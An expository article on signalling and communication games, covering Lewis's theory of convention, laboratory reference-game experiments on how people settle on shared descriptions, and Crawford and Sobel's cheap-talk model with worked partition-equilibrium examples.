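# Communication Games as Models of How Language Arises: From Lewis, Crawford and Sobel to the Laboratory

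## Lewis's signalling game and the idea of a convention

A communication game is a small mathematical model of talk. One player knows something, and a second player has to act without knowing it. The first can only send the second a message, which has no meaning when play begins and whose sending does not itself change either player's payoff. Philosophers use such games to ask how a sound or a mark could come to mean anything. Economists use them to ask how much someone with a stake in the outcome will reveal, and experimenters have had volunteers play them for money. The games belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their best-known application to language is *Convention*, a 1969 book by the American philosopher David Lewis.

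Lewis wrote his book to answer a puzzle. It seems obvious that words get their meanings by convention, since English speakers could have called a cow a wolf, and other languages have other words for both. But a convention sounds like an agreement, and people need a language before they can agree on much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1921 joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. In his foreword to Lewis's book, the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine asked what convention can be "when there can be no thought of convening".

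In *Convention*, Lewis reports further complaints from Quine and his ally Morton White. They argued that nobody remembers agreeing to the rules of a language, and that speakers cannot even state the rules they are supposed to have adopted. If some ancestor did agree to them, it is unclear why that should matter to people who have forgotten it. Quine and White concluded that people use language in regular ways and that the word "convention" adds nothing. Lewis wanted an account of convention that does not require anyone to have agreed to anything.

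### The sexton and Paul Revere

Lewis's example comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see what the British troops are doing, but Paul Revere, who will ride out to warn the countryside, cannot. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) give the full story in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The troops may stay at home, set out by land or set out by sea. The sexton may hang no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. Revere sees only the lanterns, then goes home, warns people of an attack by land, or warns them of an attack by sea.

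The basic vocabulary of the field fits this story. The sexton is the sender and Revere the receiver, though Lewis himself wrote "communicator" and "audience", as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. What the troops are doing is the state, which only the sender observes. The lanterns are the messages and Revere's response is the action. A payoff is a number for how well things turn out for a player; Blume and colleagues give both men 8 when the response fits the troops' movements and 0 when it does not. Since the two men rank the outcomes identically in every state, they are playing a common-interest game. (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of 1982 deals with players whose interests coincide only in part.)

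The lanterns are also cheap talk, the economists' name for messages that commit nobody to anything and affect payoffs only through what the receiver then does. Lighting a lantern does not itself slow the British troops. Nothing about one lantern suits it to mean land rather than sea, so its meaning has to come from how the two men use it.

A strategy is a complete plan. The sexton's strategy σ picks a message for every state, and Revere's strategy ρ picks an action for every message, so that together they lead from each state t to the action ρ(σ(t)). If state t occurs with probability P(t), the pair earns on average

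U(σ, ρ) = Σ P(t) · u(t, ρ(σ(t))),

where u is the payoff from taking that action in that state and the sum runs over all the states.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is an equilibrium for the sexton to hang one lantern if the British come by land and two if by sea, and for Revere to read the lanterns that way. If either man alone swapped the two signals, Revere would spread the wrong warning. Lewis called an equilibrium like this, in which each state has its own message and the receiver always acts correctly, a signalling system. Economists call it a separating equilibrium.

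### Sixteen pairs of strategies

The game is easiest to see whole with two states. Suppose the troops are certain to come, by land or by sea with equal probability, and the sexton can hang one lantern or two. He then has four strategies (two possible messages in each of two states), and Revere has four as well. That makes sixteen pairs. Score 1 for the right warning and 0 for the wrong one, and the average results are these, with the equilibria in bold:

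| Sexton | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always "land" | Revere: always "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one for land, two for sea | **1** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| two for land, one for sea | 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ |
| always one | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |
| always two | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |

Two pairs always succeed, and these are the signalling systems. Two always fail because each man follows a good code but not the same one. In the remaining twelve, the sexton hangs the same lanterns whatever he sees, or Revere gives the same warning whatever he sees, or both. The warning then has no connection with what the troops do, so it is right half the time.

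The four equilibria in the lower right corner are less obvious. They are pooling equilibria, in which the receiver's action does not depend on the state. Suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of an attack by land. If only the sexton begins to use a code, the outcome stays the same because Revere ignores the lanterns. If only Revere begins to pay attention, he sees one lantern every time and learns nothing. Both would gain if they adopted the same code, but the pair is still an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone. The same holds if the sexton tosses a coin to decide how many lanterns to hang, which economists call babbling. The other eight pairs that score ½ are not equilibria, because one man is following a code and his partner could gain by adopting it too.

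Van Rooy, in *Evolution of conventional meaning and conversational principles*, counts the same six equilibria and adds that the pooling ones depend on how likely each state is. If one state is more likely than the other, a receiver who ignores the messages should always act for the more likely one, so two of the four pooling equilibria disappear. The remaining two can still have a high success rate. If the troops come by land nine times in ten, a Revere who never looks at the belfry and always warns of a land attack is right nine times in ten.

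In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone present the Revere story as a two-by-two table containing only the two codes. The game then looks like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, which makes Lewis's point about arbitrariness clear. But the table leaves out strategies that carry no information, so it can't show that sender and receiver might settle into a stable arrangement that communicates nothing.

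With three states, three messages and three actions, each player has 27 strategies, so there are 729 pairs of strategies. Six of the pairs are signalling systems, since the sexton can attach any of three signals to the first state, either of the remaining two to the second, and only the last one to the third. Lewis worked out that m states and n signals give n!/(n − m)! signalling systems. A fourth signal would raise the count from six to 24.

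The larger game also has partial pooling equilibria, in which the signals distinguish some states but not others. Suppose the sexton hangs no lantern when the troops stay at home or go by land, and hangs either one or two at random when they go by sea. Revere goes home if he sees no lantern and warns of a sea attack if he sees any. With equally likely states, the pair succeeds two times in three, against one time in three for full pooling. Neither man can do better by changing only his own strategy. When the troops go by land, the sexton has no signal that would produce the right warning, because Revere takes every lantern to mean the sea. When Revere sees no lantern, home and land are equally likely, so he can do no better than pick one.

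Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *David Lewis in the Lab* that signalling systems, unlike all these other equilibria, are strict. A player who changes strategy alone does worse, whereas in a pooling equilibrium a player can often do so and lose nothing.

### What makes a code a convention

Lewis treated the choice of a code as one case of a coordination problem, a situation in which people's interests largely coincide and there are at least two stable arrangements for fitting their actions together. An arrangement is stable if everyone would rather keep to it than be the only one to depart from it. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, for example, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both parties wanted to resume, but one had to ring back while the other waited. The residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back, though the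 opposite rule would have worked nearly as well.

His first, rough definition makes a convention a regularity that everyone follows, that everyone expects the others to follow, and that everyone prefers to follow provided the others do. The fuller version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. R is a convention if and only if the following things are true, and are common knowledge in the population, whenever the situation arises:

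1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the rest to follow it.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in much the same way.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, given that at least all but one do.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

Lewis later relaxed this to allow for occasional exceptions. The lantern code meets the conditions, and the reversed code, two for land and one for sea, is the alternative that condition 5 requires. Condition 4 requires each person to want the others to conform too. Lewis imagines people who dress like the majority but enjoy having a few badly dressed neighbours to sneer at. Their uniform dress is an equilibrium, but he does not count it as a convention.

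Pooling also fails the test. If Revere never looks at the belfry, his behaviour gives the sexton no reason to keep hanging one lantern rather than two. By Lewis's definition, then, a signalling convention must be a code that works, which excludes the many stable arrangements that convey nothing. Real players of the game may still end up in those arrangements.

Lewis defines the meaning of a message by its role in a signalling system. Its indicative meaning is the state in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the action with which the receiver responds. Franke, in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, quotes Lewis's remark that he had described a case of signalling without mentioning meaning, and yet "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". Lepore and Stone find this account coarse. One lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or that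 Revere should prepare for a land attack, or both, and the game does not determine which. That seems right, and it limits the model as an account of human language, in which reporting an attack and ordering a defence are different acts.

Critics have challenged nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge described an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional, though they know of no alternative. Burge's example is an objection to how much Lewis requires people to know. It doesn't affect the signalling game, where the other code exists whether or not anyone has thought of it. *Convention for One* (2026) still describes the account in *Convention* as arguably the received view in philosophy, but argues that Lewis was wrong to think conventions need a group. In one of its examples, a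 woman named Kate sometimes takes her morning pill in the middle of the night and tips the bottle over to remind herself that she has taken it. The earlier Kate is the sender and the later Kate is the receiver. She could as easily have reversed the code. She has an advantage over the sexton and Revere, because the person who reads the signal also chose it.

### Common knowledge

Two separate people have to consider each other's expectations. Suppose the sexton thinks that Revere reads one lantern as land with probability q and as sea with probability 1 − q. Hanging one for land and two for sea then succeeds with probability q, the reversed code with probability 1 − q, and a fixed signal half the time. The sexton has a reason to prefer the first code only if q is above one half. If he has no idea how Revere will read the lanterns, all four of his strategies are equally good. Revere's best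 reading likewise depends on what he thinks the sexton will do, which depends on what the sexton thinks about him.

Lewis's remedy was common knowledge, and he was the first philosopher to analyse the idea in full. Informally, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on in an endless chain. No one can think infinitely many thoughts, so Lewis looked for a finite basis that would generate the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out his three conditions. The evening meeting at which the sexton and Revere settled their code satisfies all three. Each man has reason to believe that the meeting took place. The meeting gives each of them reason to believe that both have reason to believe it took place. It also gives each of them reason to believe that the lanterns will follow the code.

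If both men reason in the same way from the same background, and each can count on this, then each has reason to form a series of expectations about the other. Revere has reason to expect the code to be followed. He also has reason to think that the sexton remembers the meeting and would draw the same conclusion from it, so he has reason to think that the sexton expects this too. The same step can be repeated indefinitely. People could follow these reasons at every step, but Lewis thought we rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order. He later regretted the term "common knowledge", since nothing guarantees that what people have reason to believe in this way is knowledge, or even true.

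### Agreement, salience and precedent

Lewis names three things that could do what that evening's meeting did. The most effective is agreement. People who have talked the matter over know what to expect of each other. They need not promise anything, because once each has stated a present intention, each does best by doing what he has led the other to expect. The sexton and Revere fix their code this way, but they do it in English, and, as Blume and colleagues observe, their conversation lies outside the model. The example therefore shows what a signalling convention is once people have one, but does not by itself answer Quine.

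To explain how people coordinate without agreement, Lewis turned to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had, Lewis says, given him the makings of an answer to Quine and White. Schelling considered a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. He thought they would probably find each other, because each would look for a place so obvious that it must be obvious to both. An option that stands out in this way, so that people can coordinate on it without prior agreement, is called a focal point. Lewis's term is salience. When Schelling gave problems of this kind to people who could not communicate, they did much better than chance. The option they converge on could even be uniquely bad, so long as it is unique in some way that people notice and expect others to notice.

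Lewis explains the effect by people's expectations of each other. People may tend to choose the conspicuous option when they have no stronger reason to choose another, or they may only expect each other to. Either way, each has a good reason to choose it.

An option can be salient because of precedent. If two people met somewhere yesterday and have to meet again today, yesterday's place stands out because it worked. A story can also serve as a precedent. Lewis imagines telling a friend about people who lose each other in the subway and happen to meet again at Charles Street. If he and the friend are then separated in the subway, they may both go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. Once several precedents agree, each new success adds to them, and people conform because they expect others to conform or, as Lewis puts it, "we're here because we're here".

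Lewis also saw that a precedent can be ambiguous, because it resembles the present case in many ways and these can suggest different actions. Suppose I rang you, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line goes dead again. The precedent could be that I ring back or that the original caller does. Usually people notice the same resemblances, and a run of varied cases narrows the choice.

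Lepore and Stone summarize how salience and precedent together provide a reply to the regress. The first time people face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them. Because they are alike, their choices occasionally match. A success becomes a precedent, and in time the mutual expectations are firm enough to count as a convention, though nobody has proposed or accepted it.

This is a persuasive account of how meeting places and telephone habits arise, but it is weaker for signals. Salience helps with lanterns, since an empty belfry is a natural sign that nothing is happening. If the signals were two marks with no prior meaning, the two possible codes would be symmetric and neither would stand out. A precedent would then have to start with a lucky success, which is ambiguous in just the way Lewis described. Suppose the sexton puts up the first mark, the troops come by land, and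 Revere guesses land. That fits a shared code, but it fits equally well a sexton who always puts up the same mark, or a Revere who always guesses land.

As Blume and colleagues say, equilibrium analysis leaves open how players reach an equilibrium, which one they reach, and whether they reach any. Bruner and colleagues quote Adam Smith's opinion that two "savages" who had never learned to speak would "naturally begin to form" a language by uttering certain sounds for certain objects. Lewis's game turns that opinion into a question with a definite answer: can two players who share no language and see nothing salient in the signals arrive at one of the two working codes using only their own successes and failures? Mathematicians and philosophers later studied this question with formal models of learning, and experimenters studied it with people.

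## Reference games in ordinary language, from 1964

Before Lewis's book appeared, psychologists had begun to study how people settle on shared descriptions, starting with people who already spoke the same language. In a reference game, one player tries to get another to pick the right object from a set. The objects are usually figures that nobody has a name for, such as tangrams, which are silhouettes made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. The players cannot see each other, so they have to describe the object in words.

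The player who knows which figure is wanted is the sender, and the one who must find it is the receiver. Psychologists usually call them the director and the matcher. The wanted figure is the state, and the receiver's choice is the action. As in Lewis's game, both players want the same outcome. But the messages are in English, so their words already have meanings, and the receiver can usually reply.

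Krauss and Weinheimer reported the basic finding in 1964, that people's descriptions of a figure get shorter as they refer to it repeatedly. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, give the standard example. A sender starts with "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ends with "martini", a word that would have confused the receiver at the start. The change usually takes between three and six repetitions.

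Practice makes a figure easier to describe, but it does not fully explain why senders shorten their descriptions of a figure they have seen several times. In 1966 Krauss and Weinheimer compared people who talked with a listener to people who had none. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, report that people speaking into a tape recorder did not shorten their repeated descriptions as much. Practice alone should have helped both groups equally, so the listener's replies must matter. The comparison does not show whether the replies only confirm that a description has worked or also help to shape it.

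### How a pair settles on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded and transcribed everything that eight pairs of Stanford students said. An opaque screen separated the students in each pair. Both had the same 12 tangram figures on cards, the sender's in a set order and the receiver's in a random one. The sender went through the positions one by one, and the receiver rearranged her cards to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with new orders each time, in about 25 minutes.

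The senders used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards. One sender first said that a figure looked like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, then called it "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round and "the ice skater" by the last.

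Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that in conversation a description is only an offer. The sender presents a phrase, and the two move on once both believe that the receiver has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. The receiver can accept the phrase by saying "okay" or just by letting the talk continue. If she doesn't accept it, the sender may correct it or add to it, and the receiver may ask for more, suggest an addition, or replace it with a phrase of her own. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that earlier theories instead treated a speaker like a writer with distant readers, who must find a description that works by itself.

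The transcripts contain all of these moves. One sender described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The receiver asked if it was the guy pointing to the left. The sender agreed and used the receiver's phrase in the next round. So the label came from the player who did not know the state. This cannot happen in Lewis's game because the receiver cannot propose a signal.

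Much of the saving in words came from dropping this negotiation. The pairs needed only a single phrase and an "okay" for 18% of the placements in the first round, 55% in the second and 84% in the sixth.

Their theory is that the two players try to keep their joint effort low. On the older view, each speaker uses the shortest phrase that picks out the object from those still available. Fewer figures remain as a round goes on, so the older view predicts that later figures will need fewer words. In the first round they did, by 4.6 words for each further position. If only the number of remaining figures mattered, the decline should have been just as steep in the sixth round, but it was 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the players were relying on descriptions they had already accepted, regardless of which figures remained. This is probably right, but the smaller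 decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because senders who use eight words on average have few left to cut.

Different pairs gave the same figure different labels, such as "ice skater" and "ballerina". One pair never agreed about a certain figure, so the sender called it "your monk and my machine-gun", which worked because each knew what the other saw in it. But pairs came to favor the same kind of label. In the first round they described 42% of the figures both by what they resembled and by their geometry, and by the sixth round 77% of the references used a resemblance alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that it takes less work to agree on a whole ("ballerina") than on a list of parts.

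Hawkins, Frank and Goodman ran the task online, with people typing their messages instead of speaking, and analysed 83 pairs rather than eight. Each pair went through the same 12 tangrams six times. After every choice the sender saw which figure the receiver had picked, and the receiver saw the right answer. The descriptions again got shorter over the rounds. In the first round 75% of the receivers sent at least one message, often a question such as "is it standing?", compared with 4% in the last round.

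With more data, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman could also look at how the descriptions shrank. Senders dropped whole clauses and modifiers together, leaving a short label, typically an adjective and a noun. If they had simply been forgetting words, the losses would have been scattered. After a mistake on a figure, the sender cut less the next time it came up. The words most likely to survive were those the sender had used for only one figure in the first round.

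These findings support part of the collaborative account, since senders clearly respond to evidence that the receiver has understood. It is less clear that they need a conversation to get that evidence. Receivers who typed something in the first round made mistakes 20% of the time, and silent ones 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. Receivers may also have typed more when a figure was hard, which would hide some of the benefit of typing. Still, many pairs seem able to build a shorthand just by finding out which figure the partner chose.

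The basic result has held up well. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, studied pairs of people as well as people paired with a language model. The human pairs took turns describing ten tangrams. Over five rounds, their descriptions fell from 20 words to six, while the share of correct choices rose from 81% to 93%.

### What happens to a newcomer

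A shorthand that two people have built together may be useless to a third. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), the economists Weber and Camerer measured this effect. They suspected that many company mergers disappoint partly because each firm has its own habits and jargon, and they used a pair's homemade language as a small model of a company's culture.

Every player had the same 16 photographs of offices. Many contained similar things, such as people, desks and computers, but no two were the same. In each round the experimenter pointed out eight of them, in order, to the sender, who described them so that the receiver could pick out the same eight in the same order. Each player earned one dollar minus a three-hundredth of a dollar for every second they took. Two pairs worked separately for 20 rounds, with the partners swapping roles each round.

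The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 95 in the tenth and 48 in the twentieth, which raised earnings from about 17 cents a round to more than 80. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers, including their ties and hair, and later called the picture "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" and "Guy hunching". Two students named a picture "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like a professor whose class they were both taking.

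Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs. For the last ten rounds, one player from the pair that took over was the sender, and the receivers were that player's old partner and one player from the other pair. The sender spoke to both receivers at once, and each picked out pictures separately.

The average time jumped from 48 seconds to 130. In all 11 sessions that Weber and Camerer ran, it was higher in the five rounds after the merger than in the five before. The merged groups improved with practice, but in ten rounds their average never got back to the 52 seconds that the pairs had averaged just before the merger. In the last five rounds they averaged 61 seconds. That nine-second gap is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, and ten rounds are too few to show whether the merged groups would eventually have caught up.

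The merger also slowed the sender's old partner, who already knew all the labels. In the first merged round, the newcomer took 146 seconds and the old partner 114. The old partner could finish without waiting for the newcomer, but probably slowed down because the sender had to go back to long descriptions for the newcomer, which the old partner also had to listen to. By the fourth round, both receivers took about 80 seconds.

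Weber and Camerer also had five groups of three play together from the start for 20 rounds, and these were as fast as the pairs, so group size does not explain why the merged groups were slower. A newcomer to a merged group has two disadvantages: he doesn't know the sender's labels, and he has learned different ones. The experiment had no newcomers who had learned no labels at all, so we can't tell how much each disadvantage slowed the group. Weber and Camerer wondered whether a complete beginner might learn the sender's language faster than someone with habits to unlearn.

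At least one episode suggests that the old habits get in the way. One pair called a picture "coffee mugs" and the other pair called it "cupboard in back". After the merger, a newcomer found the right picture but asked, to make sure, whether there was a cupboard in the back. There was, but the irritated sender said, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" They spent nearly a minute on that one picture.

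In Lewis's terms, each pair had found a signalling system, and the two systems worked equally well until someone had to switch from one to the other. The merged players could still go back to ordinary English and describe the picture afresh. Even in their first round together, they took about half as long as pairs had needed at the start.

Before the merger, Weber and Camerer showed the players both pairs' times and asked them to predict the average for the ten merged rounds, offering a cash prize for close guesses. The average guess was 69 seconds, and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too low. Afterwards the players tended to blame people for the slower times. The absorbed players had rated their old partners 6.7 out of nine for competence, but they rated the new sender 4.8. People who use a private code every day seem to forget how much of it depends on a history that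 others don't share.

### From a pair's habits to a group's conventions

If each pair's shorthand is private, it is hard to see how a whole community comes to use the same words. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes a split among theories on this question. Models of whole populations usually gave each person one vocabulary to use with everybody and a new anonymous partner each time. Studies of conversation explained how two people adapt to each other but explained little about the community. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the focus on pairs furthest. He thought the understanding two speakers reach in the moment is what matters, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a language" in the usual sense.

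An experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) is the best evidence that people keep track of whom they are talking to. After six rounds of the tangram task, a new receiver who knew nothing of the earlier rounds replaced the old one. The senders went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. So they treated "the ice skater" as a name that worked with one person, not as the figure's name for everyone.

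People seem to lose this caution as they meet more partners. In 2010 Fay and colleagues had groups of eight play a version of the task with drawings instead of words, and each person played with the other seven in turn. At first the players started afresh with every new partner. After several changes of partner, their first drawings were closer to the ones they had settled on before. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues warn that this result rests on only four groups.

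Their own model tries to explain both the caution and the way it fades. It starts from an existing theory of how a speaker chooses words. The speaker imagines a listener who hears a description d and picks out the right object o with probability L(o | d). Each description has a score,

U(d; o) = (1 − w) · log L(o | d) − w · c(d),

where c(d) is the effort of producing d and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the speaker gives to effort. The higher the score, the more likely the speaker is to use the description.

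Suppose, using made-up numbers, that w is one half, the long martini description has a cost of 1, and the single word "martini" has a cost of 0.1. A new listener would find the figure nine times in ten from the long description, but only one time in ten from the single word. The long description then scores −0.55 and the word −1.20, so the speaker will probably give the long description. If the listener later comes to pick the right figure nine times in ten on hearing "martini", the word scores −0.10, well above the long description.

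In the older theory, words have fixed meanings that both players know, so L cannot change and the speaker would never switch. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues let the speaker be unsure what words mean to a particular partner and learn from each exchange. Their speaker has beliefs about what people in general mean by a word and about what each partner means by it. From a success with "martini", the speaker learns a lot about this partner but only a little about strangers, since the partner may be unusual. If the word works with a third and a fourth partner, the general belief shifts too, and eventually the speaker tries the word on someone new. On this account, pairs form habits and communities form conventions through the same learning process, but conventions take longer.

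That fits well with Lewis's definition of a convention. A label like "Uday Rao" is a convention between two people, and it becomes one for a larger group when people expect it to work with members they have not met. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues compared their model with a web experiment in which people changed partners within larger networks, and conclude that the model accounts for the gradual spread of labels to strangers.

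The effort term, c(d), has no counterpart in Lewis's game, so a pair that has found a signalling system there has no reason to change it. In reference games words take time, and in Weber and Camerer's version taking longer cost the players money. The shortening of descriptions is therefore evidence about how people make a working code easier to use, but much weaker evidence about how they arrive at one.

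In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 163 pairs developed short descriptions for one set of tangrams and then played with ten they had not seen, some more like the first set than others. Their agreements also carried over to the new figures, so they shared more than a list of names. They probably shared a way of looking at the figures, such as treating them all as people in various poses.

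### What English contributes

None of these experiments shows how people without a language could begin to communicate, because the players already share a language and much else. In the online study by Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, senders and receivers got nearly 80% of the figures right in the first round, though they had never discussed them before. A receiver who understood none of the messages would have picked the right figure out of 12 about 8% of the time. Lewis's question is how players get from chance to this level of success, and reference games begin after they have done so.

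English also lets the players agree openly. When a receiver asks if the figure is standing up and the sender says yes, they are agreeing on a description, much as the sexton and Revere agreed on their signals at their evening meeting. Even without such talk, a phrase like "the ice skater" gives the players a focal point that a meaningless mark would not, because it suits one figure better than the rest. Where English already has an agreed name, the players don't need to settle on one. In a pilot study, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used pictures of six common animals, and many senders said "the zebra" or "the bear" from the start.

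Blume and colleagues think it implausible that players would coordinate at once if they shared no language and their messages had no obvious link to the states, though they might learn to. Testing whether they learn requires taking English away, which economists did in the 1990s by giving players messages with no meaning.

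## Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model

Economists also studied messages with no built-in meaning, but they asked a different question from Lewis's. They wanted to know how much a person who knows the facts will reveal to someone with slightly different aims. The sexton and Revere want the same outcome, as do two students sorting tangrams, but a lobbyist and a minister agree only in part.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, credits Schelling with seeing in 1960 that talk that doesn't directly affect payoffs has different effects when interests coincide and when they conflict. If the players rank the actions identically in every state, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, no equilibrium makes either of them better off than babbling would. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel,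 1982) studies the cases in between.

### An engineer and a minister

Suppose an engineer has inspected a bridge and a minister must decide how much to spend on it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives spending on a public project as a typical application. The engineer is the sender and the minister is the receiver. The state t, which economists also call the sender's type, is the amount the bridge needs as a fraction of the largest possible budget, so it lies between 0 and 1. The engineer knows t, but the minister knows only how likely each value is. She sends him a message, and he then chooses an action a, the amount he spends.

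The minister wants a to equal t. The engineer wants a little more, t + b, where the bias b is a positive number that both of them know. In the example that Crawford and Sobel solve completely, each player's payoff falls with the square of the distance from his or her favourite amount:

minister's payoff = −(a − t)²

engineer's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

Their general results require weaker assumptions. In each state, each player must have a single best action, and the player's payoff must fall at an increasing rate as the action moves away from it. Both players must want higher actions in higher states. The sender's best action must be above the receiver's in every state or below it in every state.

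The message can be any number between 0 and 1, or anything else, provided there are enough different messages. It is cheap talk, and the engineer can send any message in any state, so she can write 0.9 even if she knows that the bridge needs 0.3. The minister cannot commit to spending what she recommends.

Talk can work here because the two agree that a bridge in worse condition should get more money. Sobel contrasts this with a job applicant who wants the highest wage she can get, whatever her ability. If some message led the employer to pay more, every applicant would send it, and the employer would learn nothing. Applicants need more than talk, such as a degree that less able people would find harder to earn. Proof also works where it is available. A pianist can show by playing that she is at least that good, though she can't prove that she is no better.

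### Why the engineer does not tell all

Suppose b is 0.05 and the minister believes every report and spends exactly the amount reported. If the bridge needs 0.50, the engineer will report 0.55 and get the outcome she prefers. A minister who knows this will subtract 0.05 from her reports, and the engineer will then add 0.10 instead.

No code can fully reveal the state in equilibrium, however small the bias is. If the minister could work out the state exactly, he would spend exactly t. The engineer could then send the message she would have sent in state t + b, and he would spend t + b, the amount she prefers.

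Honesty fails because the states form a continuum, which lets the engineer exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed the sender, then in state 0 she could claim to be in state ¼, and the action would miss her favourite action by 1/16 instead of 3/16. So she lies. But with a bias below ⅛, the smallest lie would overshoot her favourite action by more than the truth falls short of it, and honesty would be an equilibrium. With states a distance d apart, honesty is an equilibrium as long as the bias b is no more than d/2. Lewis's game has two or three distinct states, so a sexton who wanted slightly more alarm than Revere did would have no reason to hang the wrong number of lanterns.

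Even with a bias of 3/16, the four-state game allows some communication. If the states are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0 or one of the other three. The receiver chooses 0 after the first message and ½, the average of the other three states, after the second. In state 0 the sender wants 3/16, which is closer to 0 than to ½, so she reports the state truthfully. In state ¼ she wants 7/16, and in the higher states she wants still more, so she prefers ½ and has no reason to claim falsely that the state is 0.

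### Why the states fall into intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their game, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the actual state. Economists call this a partition equilibrium. Wolitzky sets out a modern version of the proof, which is easy for non-specialists to follow.

Of any two amounts that the minister spends in an equilibrium, the engineer prefers the one closer to t + b. She is indifferent in the one state where t + b lies halfway between them. In lower states she prefers the lower amount, and in higher states the higher one. So every state that leads to the lower amount lies below every state that leads to the higher amount. Because this holds for any two amounts, the states that lead to each amount form an interval.

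The number of intervals is also limited. At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the engineer is indifferent between the two amounts the minister might spend, and her favourite amount is b higher than the boundary. A minister who knows that the state is below the boundary spends no more than the boundary, so the lower amount is at least b below the engineer's favourite. Because she is indifferent, the higher amount is equally far above it, and the two amounts differ by at least 2b. With b at 0.05, no more than 11 such amounts fit between 0 and 1. This shows that the number of intervals is finite, though the real maximum is much smaller.

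Even if the engineer has a million messages to choose from, in equilibrium the minister responds to each with one of only a few amounts. Messages that lead to the same amount are therefore synonyms. An engineer who wants 0.55 can write "0.55", but no message will make the minister spend that sum unless it is one of those amounts.

Each boundary must fall at a state where the engineer is indifferent between the amounts that the messages on either side lead to. If she strictly preferred the lower amount there, she would also prefer it in states just above the boundary and would switch messages in those states.

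### Equal chances and squared losses

Suppose now that every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A minister who learns only that t lies in a certain interval does best to spend the amount at its midpoint. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ = 1. Here n is the number of intervals. At a boundary tᵢ, the engineer's favourite tᵢ + b must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals:

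(tᵢ + b) − (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 = (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 − (tᵢ + b)

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. For her favourite to be halfway between the two amounts, the upper amount must be 2b further from the boundary than the lower one. Each amount is in the middle of its interval, so a 2b difference in distance from the boundary means a 4b difference in length.

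If the first interval has length x, the lengths are x, x + 4b, x + 8b and so on. They add up to nx + 2n(n − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, n intervals are possible only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1

An equilibrium with two intervals therefore requires a bias below 1/4, one with three requires a bias below 1/12, and one with four a bias below 1/24. At b = 1/4 or more, the first of two intervals would have no length, so babbling is the only equilibrium. Nothing the engineer says will then change what the minister spends, even if she knows exactly what the bridge needs and he badly wants to know.

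The intervals get longer towards the top of the scale because the engineer is biased upwards. A message that little money is needed is fairly precise, since she would rarely want to send it falsely. A message that a lot is needed covers a wide range. Even a tiny bias makes messages at the top of the scale imprecise. When b is 0.001, up to 22 intervals are possible, and with 22 the highest still covers almost 9% of the range.

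### A bias of one twentieth

With b = 1/20, the condition becomes n(n − 1) < 10, so there can be one, two or three intervals. With three intervals, the lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x = 0.133. The boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the minister spends 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733.

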